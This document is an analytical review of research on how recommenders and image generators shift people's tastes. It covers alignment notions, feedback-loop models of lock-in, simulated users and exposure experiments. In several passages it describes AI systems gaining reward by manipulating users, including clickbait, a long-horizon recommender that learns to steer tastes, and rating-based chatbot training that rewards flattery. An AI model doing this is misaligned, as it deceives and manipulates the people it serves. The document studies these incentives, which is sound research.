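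A short planning horizon rules out some kinds of influence, because a system that plans two steps ahead can't carry out a plan that takes ten. But it can also encourage influence that later backfires. Clickbait gets a click now and lowers the user's trust later, so a system that counts only the next click will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not.

Influencing a person can score higher than doing nothing over medium horizons but lower over short and long ones. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, like a fad that wears off. After four steps, the influencing policy has −3 points against 4 for doing nothing. It leads by 10 to 6 after six steps and by 19 to 15 after fifteen, but trails by 15 to 16 after sixteen.

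The calculation for Bob assumes that −100 from the old Bob and +100 from the new one are in the same units. One could object that if Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should be much more negative. Carroll and colleagues reply that the new Bob could then raise his own figure, and there is no obvious place to stop. The panel's marks have the same problem, since a 4 from a panel that loves gloss may not mean the same as a 4 from the panel as it was in January.

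### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, or what it would mean for a system to act as people want. The notions differ in which taste the system should serve.

| Notion | Taste that scores each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The taste the person has at that step | Rewards moving people to tastes that are easy to please |
| Final reward | The taste the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
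| Initial reward | The taste the person started with | Can entrench that taste, or lead to a life the person comes to hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The taste the person would have had at that step without the system | Gives up on improving taste beyond that, and still permits some harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The current taste, but taste must develop exactly as it would have without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |
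| Myopic reward | The current taste, looking one step ahead | Permits clickbait and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | One taste chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every taste the person could come to have | A single unfavourable taste can rule out all action |

Several of these correspond to the philosophers' standards. Real-time reward is close to the standard of the present public, initial reward is close to a standard with a fixed date, and privileged reward could stand for an ideal judge. Natural shifts reward matches the option of excluding only the system's own influence on taste.

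The recommender that converts Bob is maximizing real-time reward. Final reward favors converting him even over a single step, because only his rating as a believer counts, not his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because the rater judges a reply after reading it, when any flattery in it has already had its effect.

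Under initial reward, a system can still gain by influencing a person's tastes, even though new tastes never count. If Bob starts out as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he drifts away.

An assistant that optimizes for initial reward can also push people away from the taste it serves. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The assistant serves this ambition by pushing him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it and rates every further step at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because it counts only his original ambition.

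The natural shifts reward protects Bob, who would have stayed a non-believer if left alone, but it doesn't protect Derek. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition and never acted on it, so the assistant still has to serve that ambition. A privileged reward also makes the assistant serve the ambition if someone chooses it as the correct taste.

Constrained real-time reward avoids these cases by forbidding any policy that changes how a person's taste develops. It would also forbid a generator from helping people to see more in pictures, and in most of the examples it allows only the policy of doing nothing. Under myopic reward, the system leaves Bob alone if he starts as a non-believer but keeps showing him the material if he starts as a believer.

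Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD themselves. It first requires a policy *π* to be unambiguously desirable, which means that every taste the person could come to have must rate it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

*EU* is the expected total reward by a given taste, and *noop* means doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that can't be made better by one taste without becoming worse by another. This permits influence that the person would approve of both before and after it. But the non-believing Bob rates every showing below doing nothing, so the recommender can't act.

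That result makes sense for Bob but is bad for art. If Parisians in 1860 would have rated a room of Monets below an empty room, ParetoUD would have ruled out the exhibition, however much they might later have come to love the paintings.

Carroll and colleagues use these small examples to show that each notion fails in at least one case. The examples don't show how often a notion would fail with real people or prove that every possible notion must fail, though the authors suspect that no definitive one exists.

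Another of the paper's examples gives a stronger reason to doubt that a formula will settle the matter. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she doesn't want when she is tired but does want when she is energized. The states, actions and rewards have exactly the same structure as in Bob's case, yet many people who want the recommender to leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. The same numbers could also describe a music teacher who makes a reluctant student sit through late Beethoven. The mathematics shows that influence increases reward, but whether it corrupts or educates the person depends on facts outside the model.

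Several of the notions also require defining what it means for a system to do nothing, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard in practice. For an image generator, doing nothing could mean showing the panel a blank screen, stock photographs or the work of human illustrators, and each would leave the panel with a different taste.

### Drift that nothing rewards

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which no training step takes the future into account. A generator makes pictures, people pick the ones they like, and developers train the next version on those picks. Meanwhile, people's taste moves toward what the generator shows them.

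A list of features *φ(x)* describes each style *x*, and a matching list of weights *w* describes people's shared taste. The score of a style is the weighted sum of its features, written *w·φ(x)*. People see *K* pictures drawn from the generator's current output and choose one according to the Luce rule:

$$P(\text{choose } x_k) = \frac{e^{\tau\, w_t \cdot \varphi(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau\, w_t \cdot \varphi(x_j)}}$$

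The number *τ* (tau) sets how strongly the scores affect which picture people choose. When *τ* is near zero, people choose almost at random, and when it is large, they nearly always choose the picture with the highest score. With two pictures, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model.

Developers then retrain the generator. If *p* is a style's share of the output, its share in the next round is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x).$$

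*H* is the factor by which people's choices multiply a style's share. It is above 1 for styles that win more often than chance and below 1 for styles that win less often. *η* (eta) is the fraction of the training data that comes from people's picks. The rest is reference data, a fixed collection in which each style's share is *p*<sub>ref</sub>. Reference data is training material, so it is not the same as a frozen reference.

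Finally, taste moves:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

Here *φ* with a bar is the average of the new output's features, and *β* (beta) is the adaptation rate. With *β* at 0.2, people's taste each round is 80% their previous taste and 20% what they have just seen. Wei and colleagues also cap the length of *w* at 1, but this doesn't affect the example that follows.

### Two styles, twenty rounds

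Suppose the generator makes glossy pictures, with features (1, 0), and matte ones, with features (0, 1). At first, 60 percent of its pictures are glossy and 40 percent are matte. Taste starts at (0.5, 0.5), so people like both styles equally. They choose between two pictures at a time with sharpness 1, the adaptation rate is 0.2, and all the training data comes from their picks.

Let *p* be the glossy share. Both pictures in a pair are glossy with probability *p*², and a glossy picture must then win. The pair is mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and the glossy picture then wins with a probability that depends on taste. With *σ* as in the Bradley-Terry formula, the new glossy share is therefore

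$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,\sigma(w_{\text{glossy}} - w_{\text{matte}}).$$

In the first round people have no preference, so they choose the glossy item in half of the mixed pairs. The glossy share therefore stays at 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.60. But people have now seen more gloss than matte, so their taste for gloss becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.52. In the second round they choose the glossy item in 51 percent of the mixed pairs, and the glossy share rises to 0.605.

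| Round | Glossy share of output | Taste (glossy, matte) | Average score by current taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0% | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 60.0% | (0.520, 0.480) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 60.5% | (0.537, 0.463) | 0.51 |
| 3 | 61.4% | (0.552, 0.448) | 0.51 |
| 5 | 64.2% | (0.582, 0.418) | 0.52 |
| 10 | 76.4% | (0.676, 0.324) | 0.59 |
| 15 | 91.6% | (0.807, 0.193) | 0.76 |
| 20 | 98.8% | (0.918, 0.082) | 0.91 |

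A company that tracked only the average score would see it rise from 0.50 to 0.91. But by people's original taste, every picture of either kind scores 0.50, so the output is no better than at the start. The whole rise is taste drift, and all of that drift is induced shift, because taste in this model changes only in response to the output. If people's taste had not changed, the output would have stayed at 60 percent glossy indefinitely.

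The loop can also settle on a style that people liked less at first. If the same generator starts with people who mildly prefer matte, at (0.45, 0.55), the glossy share first falls to about 58 percent. But people still see more gloss than matte, and by the third round they prefer gloss. The glossy share then rises until gloss eventually takes over, which happens here because gloss was common at the start.

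### Lock-in

Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data comes from people's picks, every style is a possible end point. If the output is all one style and taste matches that style exactly, neither will change again.

They also prove that the system converges to these end points from nearby. The share of all other styles shrinks toward zero at least as fast as a geometric sequence if the output is already close enough to a single style, taste is close enough to that style's features, and no other style has identical features. Offering people more pictures at a time speeds this up, because the favoured style has more chances to be chosen.

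The conditions for "close enough" are strict. In the two-style example, the output must be more than about 95 percent glossy and taste must be within 0.25 of (1, 0). The run in the table first meets both conditions in round 17, when most of the change is over. Wei and colleagues write in their introduction that any item with even a slight advantage eventually dominates, which is a broader claim than the theorem supports.

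The case of only two equally distinct styles shows why lock-in starts earlier. Once gloss accounts for more than half of the output and more than half of people's taste, it wins most comparisons with the other style, so its share of the output rises. People keep seeing mostly gloss, so their taste continues to favor it, and neither the output nor the taste can shift back. This argument no longer works when there are many styles that share features.

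Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with real generators and simulated judges. One generator was an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each round, it made 10,000 images, and the researchers selected 5,000 using a formula that simulated people's choices, then retrained the model on those. When the formula initially favored airplanes, their share of the images rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in twenty rounds. When it initially favored cats, cats came to dominate instead. The other generator was a small language model that wrote news items. When the starting taste was for sports, sports rose to over 90 percent of its items in ten rounds.

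These runs mainly show output becoming homogeneous under a nearly constant taste, which would happen even if people could not be influenced. The judges favored only airplanes from the start, and the adaptation rate was 0.01, so after twenty rounds the starting taste still made up about 82 percent of the current one. Raising the rate to 0.3 slowed the homogenization, because the simulated taste first moved toward the varied early output and became less selective.

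### Mixing in reference data

The remedy is to train partly on reference data. Wei and colleagues prove that the system has a single stable outcome, which it reaches from every starting point, if

$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2 + e^{2\tau}), \quad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

The two constants limit how strongly a round of picking and retraining can amplify a small difference in output or in taste. If picks make up a small enough part of the training data, each round shrinks such differences, and any two histories of the system converge. This condition does not depend on the adaptation rate, so the guarantee holds however quickly people's taste changes.

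The condition is far too strict to be a practical guide. With the choice sharpness of 1 used in the example, picks must make up less than 0.3 percent of the training data. With the sharpness of 5 used in the experiments, the limit is about one part in ten billion. Picks made up 10 percent of the data in those experiments, and the ten classes still stayed close to equal shares whether the simulated judges began by favouring airplanes or cats. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

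The two-style example needs much less reference data. Suppose that data is half glossy and half matte. If it makes up more than a fifth of the training data, every starting point leads to an even split. With equal parts reference data and picks, the glossy share falls from 60 to about 50 percent in ten rounds, and taste ends up almost neutral. With only a tenth reference data, glossy outputs remain the majority, but their share levels off at about 87 percent.

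The outcome depends on the contents of the reference data, which Wei and colleagues treat as a design choice. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 percent of the output, and calculated the most efficient mix of reference data that should guarantee this. With about a third of the training data drawn from that mix, all four classes were above 8 percent at round twenty, despite an initial preference for airplanes.

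Reference data prevents a runaway, but in the model people's taste still ends up matching whatever the generator shows, and developers now have a large influence on what that is. If they use a collection of pictures from before the generator existed, the choices of an earlier public will permanently influence the output. This has some of the appeal and some of the faults of a standard with a fixed date. For example, a collection made in Paris in 1860 would have kept pulling the output away from Impressionism.

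### What the models assume about people

Carroll and colleagues assume very little about how taste changes. Their rule *T* can describe people who are stubborn, fickle or easily led, so their model cannot predict what will happen to a real panel. It shows what the best policy would be if people responded in a given way, but a real system may never find that policy, as the distinction between present, revealed and pursued incentives shows.

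Wei and colleagues predict much more because they assume much more. In their taste equation, people's tastes move in a straight line toward the average of everything the generator shows, including pictures that nobody picked. The equation has no term for films, friends or anything else outside the system. It also guarantees that at every end point people like what they see, in the proportions in which they see it, so this match is an assumption of the model and can't count as a finding.

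The main model also assumes that everyone shares the same taste. Wei and colleagues sketch a version in which several groups adapt at different speeds, but leave open whether the groups' tastes would remain different. Under the straight-line rule, their tastes would converge once the output settled, because every group would be moving toward the same average. Modeling groups that see different pictures, or that define themselves against each other, would require a different equation.

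Some of the assumptions matter less. Wei and colleagues consider people whose response levels off when the output is far from their taste, and people who adapt more or less depending on how similar the output is to their taste. The single-style end points remain in both cases, since someone whose taste already matches the output has no reason to change. Showing how easily the system reaches those end points would require new proofs.

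The direction of the drift matters most. Suppose people tire of what is common, so that each round their taste moves a fifth of the way toward the opposite of the output's mix. If 60 percent of the output is glossy, for example, taste moves toward (0.4, 0.6). The generator, the choice rule and everything else in the two-style example stay the same. The glossy share now falls to about 50 percent by round ten, dips slightly below that and settles at an even split, so neither style locks in, even without reference data.

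Wei and colleagues support their own assumption by citing studies of the text people write with AI help, the opinions people hold after using a biased writing assistant, and the variety in what people create with AI. None of these studies measures whether people come to like a style more after seeing more of it, which only experiments on exposure and liking can show.

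## Simulated recommender systems

Researchers can't directly observe whether real users' tastes have changed, but they can in a simulation, where each user's taste is a number in the program. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) used simulated users to test a way of forecasting, before a company deploys a recommender, how it will change people's tastes.

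### Tastes on a circle

In the simulation, every taste and every item is a direction on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's taste, so it is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposites. Users start with tastes around 130°, and the catalogue has the same number of items in every direction.

At each step the recommender shows a slate, a selection of items that may lean toward one part of the circle. The user picks one item by the rule

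$$P(\text{pick } x) \propto s(x)\, e^{\beta \cos(\text{angle between } x \text{ and taste})}$$

where *s(x)* is the share of such items in the slate and *β* is how reliably the user picks what suits them. Carroll and colleagues made *β* depend on the user's taste. It has one peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. Users near 270° therefore get more value out of the same slate, and a recommender can gain by moving people there.

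Users' tastes change because they adapt to the feed they expect. After seeing a slate of recommendations, they expect later slates to contain more of whatever was most common in it. They then tend to adopt a taste that will let them enjoy those slates, though they give more weight to the taste they already have. Someone who expects to hear mostly jazz, for example, has some reason to come to like jazz. This rule is adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences.

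The team trained one recommender to maximize the value of the next choice and another to maximize total value over time. The long-horizon recommender moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-horizon recommender had the same effect, but much more weakly. When users saw random slates, their tastes stayed more spread out and drifted the other way, toward 80°.

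### Forecasting a shift before deployment

A real company has records of slates and choices, but not of tastes. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a predictor on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, without giving it the users' tastes or the rule for how those tastes change. The predictor estimates a user's current taste from their history, and the choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of their next pick. Training improves the estimates by comparing predicted picks with recorded ones.

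To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program has it choose a slate, simulates the user's pick, adds both to the history and re-estimates the user's taste. Repeating this many times gives an expected path for the user's taste. For users whose taste an earlier recommender has already changed, another model estimates their original taste from their later choices, so that the program can replay their history under a different recommender.

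The predictor did almost as well on new histories as an ideal calculation that used the exact rule for how taste changes. But it had to be given the choice rule. A listener who picks jazz 60 percent of the time might like it mildly and choose carefully, or love it and choose carelessly, and the picks alone may not show which. In the tests, a moderately wrong choice rule did little harm to the estimates, but a more seriously wrong one made them worse.

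### Three yardsticks

Suppose a recommender has moved a user's taste from 130° to 270°, and the user now picks an item at 270°. The item scores the maximum of 1 by the shifted taste but −0.77, the cosine of 140°, by the initial taste. If the user's taste would have drifted to 80° on a random feed, the item scores −0.98 by that taste.

Carroll and colleagues scored every choice in these three ways, based on the users' true tastes. The table gives the total value of a user's choices, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

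| Taste that scores the choices | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted taste | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial taste | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Taste under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.7 | 6.3 | 12.9 | 16.1 |

A company that looked only at the first row would choose the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, which scores 7.49. Judged by the users' initial taste, the same choices score −0.08, about the same as items picked at random from this catalogue, which would average zero by any fixed taste.

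The penalized recommenders lose points when their users' choices look worse by one of the other two tastes. Write *R* for the total value by each taste, and *ν* (nu) for the weight of each penalty. The recommender then maximizes

$$R_{\text{shifted}} - \nu_1(R_{\text{shifted}} - R_{\text{initial}}) - \nu_2(R_{\text{shifted}} - R_{\text{random}}),$$

which is the same as

$$(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,R_{\text{shifted}} + \nu_1 R_{\text{initial}} + \nu_2 R_{\text{random}}.$$

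Adding the penalty is therefore equivalent to maximizing a weighted average of the three yardsticks. The experiments weighted them equally, which corresponds to setting both penalties at one third. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's score fell from 7.49 to 5.28 when judged by users' shifted tastes and rose from −0.08 to 6.21 when judged by their initial tastes. It also had the highest sum of the three scores, but it was trained to maximize that sum, so this is evidence that the training worked, not that users were better off.

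Items chosen under the penalized recommender suited the users' initial taste (6.21) better than their taste at the time (5.28). Their taste had still moved, and the recommender was partly serving their initial taste. The penalty doesn't measure how far taste moves. If a user's taste moves from 130° to 170° and the user picks an item at 150°, both tastes value the item equally, so the comparison with the initial taste adds no penalty despite the 40° shift.

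The forecasts understated the problem. When estimated tastes were used instead of the true ones, the unpenalized long-horizon recommender scored 5.58 by shifted taste and 1.28 by initial taste, a gap of 4.30 compared with the true gap of 7.57. The penalized recommender still scored higher on the sum, so the method could help a company choose between two recommenders even when its estimate of the size of the shift is very inaccurate.

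Carroll and colleagues say they designed the experiment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The results therefore show that a system trained this way can learn to exploit a weakness if users have it. The results can't show that some tastes make people easier to please, or that people adapt their taste to the feed they expect.

### The random baseline

The third yardstick is meant to represent how a person's taste would have developed naturally. Ideally, it would be based on someone who could take in all the available content and choose freely among it. Since nobody can do that, Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as an approximation.

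But a random feed is not much like life without a recommender. People without a music app hear songs from friends, on the radio and in shops, not at random from a catalogue of millions. A random feed also reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If 60 percent of the pictures on a site are glossy, about 60 percent of a random feed will be too, and in the earlier two-style example that was enough to start moving people's taste toward gloss. If an image generator made most of those pictures, the baseline includes the generator's influence, which it was meant to exclude.

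The penalty also discourages recommenders from helping people learn to like new things. Suppose a recommender leads a pop fan to string quartets, which the fan comes to love. Quartets score low by the fan's initial tastes, and a random feed might have included too few of them to change those tastes. Both comparisons would then count against the recommender, even if the fan is glad of the change.

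Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They describe their two comparison tastes as an incomplete list of changes that are probably safe, and say a large departure from them should prompt a closer look. They also don't want a system that tries to keep people's taste fixed. Their approach is reasonable when a person reviews the flagged cases. But once the penalty is part of the training, the recommender learns to avoid such changes before anyone can judge whether they are good.

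### Other kinds of simulated user

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes models of changing taste that take a rule from existing research from those that learn one from data. The forecasting method learns its rule, but it was tested on simulated users that followed a rule from economics. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues object that Carroll and colleagues did not discuss whether that rule applies to people using recommenders.

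Curmei and colleagues simulated users whose tastes change through three effects that psychologists have studied. Under the mere exposure effect, people like things more after seeing them repeatedly, so a user's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each item shown. Wei and colleagues' equation has the same form. Under operant conditioning, taste moves toward items that turn out better than expected and away from items that turn out worse. Under hedonic adaptation, taste returns to a personal baseline whatever the user sees.

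These users react very differently to a recommender that always shows their current favourite. With mere exposure, their taste settles on that one item. With conditioning, they come to expect the pleasure, get bored and eventually take up something else. With adaptation, their taste drifts back to where it began. A forecast of lock-in therefore depends heavily on which effect dominates. Curmei and colleagues did not test their models on data from real recommenders.

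They also designed a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's taste has just moved. With mere-exposure users, this keeps taste circling through the catalogue. The recommender produced higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard method that provably makes the best trade-off between the two when taste is fixed. A company that tracked ratings and variety would see both improve, although the improvement came from changing users' taste.

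### The diversity paradox

Some studies find that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied while concentrating total demand on fewer items. These two effects, together called the diversity paradox, are compatible. If a hundred shoppers with different habits all add the same three bestsellers to their baskets, every basket becomes more varied and the bestsellers take a larger share of sales.

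Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. They tested eight recommenders, retrained them regularly and varied how often the simulated users followed the recommendations. By the end, users who followed them more often generally spread their consumption more evenly. The difference was slight on Amazon and clear on Last.fm.

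On Amazon, total demand became more concentrated. The researchers measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items get nearly all the sales. With one recommender, the coefficient was 0.71 if people ignored the recommendations and 0.95 if they always followed them. On Last.fm, the differences were small.

Barlacchi and colleagues call the gain in individual variety illusory, because each person's consumption became less varied over the two years however often they followed recommendations. That conclusion seems too strong. A recommender's effect is the difference between people with and without it at the same date, and that comparison often still shows a gain. The decline over time was similar no matter how often people followed recommendations, so other rules in the simulation may have produced it. For instance, when simulated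 users chose for themselves, 40 percent of their options came from the things they had consumed most.

People can spread their consumption more evenly without exploring anything new. With one of the recommenders on Last.fm, people mostly redistributed their listening among music they already knew. The simulation also tracks what people consume, not what they like.

### Language models as users

Some researchers replace the equations with language models that simulate users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had about 5,000 of these agents choose office products and almost 20,000 choose toys. In each of 15 rounds, every agent saw five products and picked one, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on the picks. In most cases, the products shown to each agent came to cover a narrower range of categories. The study did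 not measure whether the agents' tastes also narrowed.

In *SimUSER*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) showed 50 agents only action and horror films, and had them rate 500 randomly chosen films after 5, 20 and 50 pages of recommendations. The agents came to rate action and horror higher, particularly after more than 20 pages, and tended to rate genres very different from these lower.

This resembles the mere exposure effect, but it may have another cause. The agents keep a memory of the films they have liked and disliked, and consult it when they rate new ones. An agent whose recent memories are all of action and horror might rate those genres higher for that reason alone. The language model was probably also trained on many descriptions of how people react to repetition. Bougie and Watanabe say that the result needs further validation.

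*A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the same simulator and found more reason for caution. The test changed only the instruction about how active an agent was, which should affect how long the agent browses but not what it likes. When half the films on offer were good matches, average satisfaction on a ten-point scale was 4.85 for inactive agents and 7.12 for active ones. When only one film in ten was a good match, the averages were 3.89 and 6.03, so active agents were more satisfied with the worse list than inactive agents were with the better one. Among real users of the film site MovieLens, by contrast, the more active ones give lower ratings on average.

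Developers check such agents against human data. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares its simulated users with people's past preferences and ratings, and with the results of real trials of food recommendations. An agent could pass all these checks and still change its taste in ways that no person would, because matching people's current tastes does not ensure that it matches how those tastes develop.

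### What real data would need to contain

Platforms already record what each person saw and what they picked, which is much of the data the forecasting method uses. The records should come from several recommenders, preferably including one close to the chosen baseline, because records from only one give little evidence of how users would respond to another. In the simulation, half of the training histories came from a recommender that showed random slates 80 percent of the time.

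*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) suggests logging, with each recommendation, an item that the system might have shown instead and the relative probability of the two. Many systems choose partly at random, so ordinary use would then contain many small experiments. These give an estimate of the effect of a kind of content as the system delivers it. If the system's glossy pictures also tend to be brighter, for example, the estimate for gloss includes the effect of brightness.

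The company would also need evidence for its choice rule. It can reject a rule that predicts people's picks badly, but two rules can predict the picks equally well and still imply different tastes. The company could check the rule separately by asking some users to rate the same items every few months.

The most direct test would be to forecast how a new recommender will shift users' tastes, give it to a randomly chosen group of users, and compare their later ratings with the forecast and with the ratings of a group that kept the old recommender. Carroll and colleagues tested their forecasts only on simulated users.

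## Laboratory experiments on exposure and liking

Wei and colleagues assume in their model that people's taste moves toward whatever they see, and Curmei and colleagues assume the same for one group of their simulated users. Psychologists have tested this on real people since the 1960s. People often like things more after seeing them repeatedly, but only up to a point, and the effect may depend on how good the things are. Seeing a run of very attractive things may also make everything else look worse.

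### Liking rises and then falls

The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed the mere exposure effect in a technical report, *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965), and later wrote a journal article with the same title. "Mere" exposure means only that a person is in a position to perceive something. Nobody has to praise it, explain it or reward the person for looking.

Some of the evidence came from word counts, which showed, for example, that "improve" is at least 25 times as common in English as "deteriorate". This fits the idea that people like what they see often, but writers may have more reason to use pleasant words. Zajonc therefore also drew on experiments with nonsense words and symbols, in which the researchers controlled how often people saw each one.

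Many more experiments followed. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, summarize two reviews that pooled their results. Robert Bornstein's review covered the first two decades and found that liking rises with the first exposures, reaches a peak and then declines. A later review by Montoya and colleagues fitted a curve to each of 268 sets of results from 81 articles. The curve had the form

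$$L(n) = a + bn - cn^2,$$

where *L* is how much people like something after *n* exposures. When *b* and *c* are both positive, as they were overall, the curve is an upside-down U with its peak at *n* = *b*/2*c*.

Suppose liking starts at 3 on a scale of 1 to 7, with *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.005. Liking reaches 4.5 after ten exposures, peaks at 5 after twenty, and returns to 3 after forty. A researcher who stopped at ten exposures would report a strong mere exposure effect, while one who compared only the starting rating with the rating after forty would find no effect.

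The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained the curve by saying that people find a new thing more pleasant as they get used to it, but also get bored with it. In their review, Montoya and colleagues challenge this theory and three others. They also found an exception to the curve for sounds, which people liked less at first and more later. A separate review of music research found that 50 of 57 studies fitted an upside-down U or one side of it. This is a weak test, because a steady rise or a steady fall would also count as a fit. Still, Sguerra and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall in how people listened to new songs on a streaming service.

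The effect varies a lot in size between experiments, and even in direction. Curmei and colleagues describe one experiment in which people saw pictures of invented products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each extra exposure made people rate a product's proportions about 0.2 points higher on a 7-point scale. The gain was only 0.03 points when the experimenters drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. In another experiment, people looked at paintings for three periods of 15 seconds, and their happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points out of 100.

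These results are compatible, because someone can be bored with a painting after 45 seconds and still be glad to see it next week. Since taste is a lasting disposition, a rating taken during or just after exposure is weak evidence about it, whichever way the rating moves.

The curves also describe repeated exposure to the same thing, whereas an image generator repeats a style but seldom a picture. Viewers might therefore keep getting used to a glossy style without seeing any one glossy picture often enough to tire of it. Or they might tire of the style itself, and the drift would eventually reverse.

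### Impressionist paintings in a lecture hall

The French painter Gustave Caillebotte bought his friends' Impressionist paintings when hardly anyone else wanted them, and left his collection to the French state when he died in 1894. After years of negotiation, the state accepted only about half of it. The artists he collected are now central to the Impressionist canon. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure*, Cutting (2003) asked whether the public likes canonical paintings partly because it sees them often.

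Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, took 66 pictures from the collection and paired each with another by the same artist, similar in style, date and subject. He and an assistant then found 4,232 reproductions of the 132 pictures in 980 books from the university's libraries. When students chose the picture they preferred from each pair, they tended to pick the one that appeared in more books. The preference was stronger when the difference in appearances was bigger, with a correlation of 0.54. Yet the students said they recognized fewer than 3 percent of the pictures.

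Editors may print some pictures more often because they are better. Cutting tried to rule this out by testing more than 60 children aged 6 to 9. They chose the more widely printed picture 51 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. He concluded that adults' preferences come from years of exposure that children haven't had. But children also lack the practice that Hume thought a judge of art needs, so they might have missed the better pictures' merits.

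Cutting's final experiment is more convincing, because he controlled some of the exposure. At the start of 21 lectures in a course on perception, he projected a dozen or so of the paintings for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the term, students could see the less widely printed picture in each of 51 pairs four times and the more widely printed one once. At a later lecture, 12 to 84 days after the exposures, 116 students saw the pairs side by side and chose the picture they liked better.

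Students who had seen the pictures in lectures chose the more widely printed picture in each pair 48 percent of the time. An earlier class, which had not seen the pictures in lectures, chose it 57 percent of the time. In 41 of the 51 pairs, a smaller share of students chose the more widely printed picture than in the earlier class.

The lectures seem to have cancelled the advantage of the widely printed pictures without clearly reversing it, since 52 to 48 is close to an even split. That is still a large effect for three extra glimpses of each picture. Cutting did not assign students to the two classes at random, and the classes took the course two years apart. But a class from the year in between agreed closely with the first class on the pairs that both saw, so a difference between year groups probably doesn't explain the change.

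Cutting argues that if students had judged the pictures by quality alone, a few projected slides should not have affected their choices. He accepts that quality could also play a part, but prefers to explain all the results by exposure. The experiment does not support going that far, because he had matched the pictures so closely that there may have been little difference in quality for the students to notice.

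Cutting also describes a feedback loop much like the generator's. Museums and publishers reproduce certain paintings, the public comes to like them, and its enthusiasm rewards the museums and publishers for their choices. He doesn't think this is regrettable, and suggests it helps keep a culture steady.

### Kinkade and Millais

Four philosophers tried a similar experiment that included paintings they considered bad. In *How do you know if ‘bad’ art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) describe repeatedly showing people works by John Everett Millais and Thomas Kinkade. Millais was a respected English painter of the nineteenth century. Kinkade was an American whose work one critic called "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". The pictures included Millais's *Blow, Blow Thou Winter Wind* and Kinkade's *A Peaceful Retreat*, according to Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad,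 Science Confirms*.

After repeated exposure, people liked the Kinkades less, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not fall. In a University of Leeds press release, *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, Matthew Kieran, one of the philosophers, says that people liked the Millais paintings more, but the team's own article doesn't make that claim.

If exposure affected liking only through familiarity, it should have affected both painters' work in the same way. Meskin and colleagues conclude that the effect of exposure depends on the value of the art. One natural explanation is that each new look gives people another chance to notice what is in a picture. They may find more to like in a Millais but nothing beyond the glow in a Kinkade. Hume similarly thought that showy writing pleases at first and then loses its appeal.

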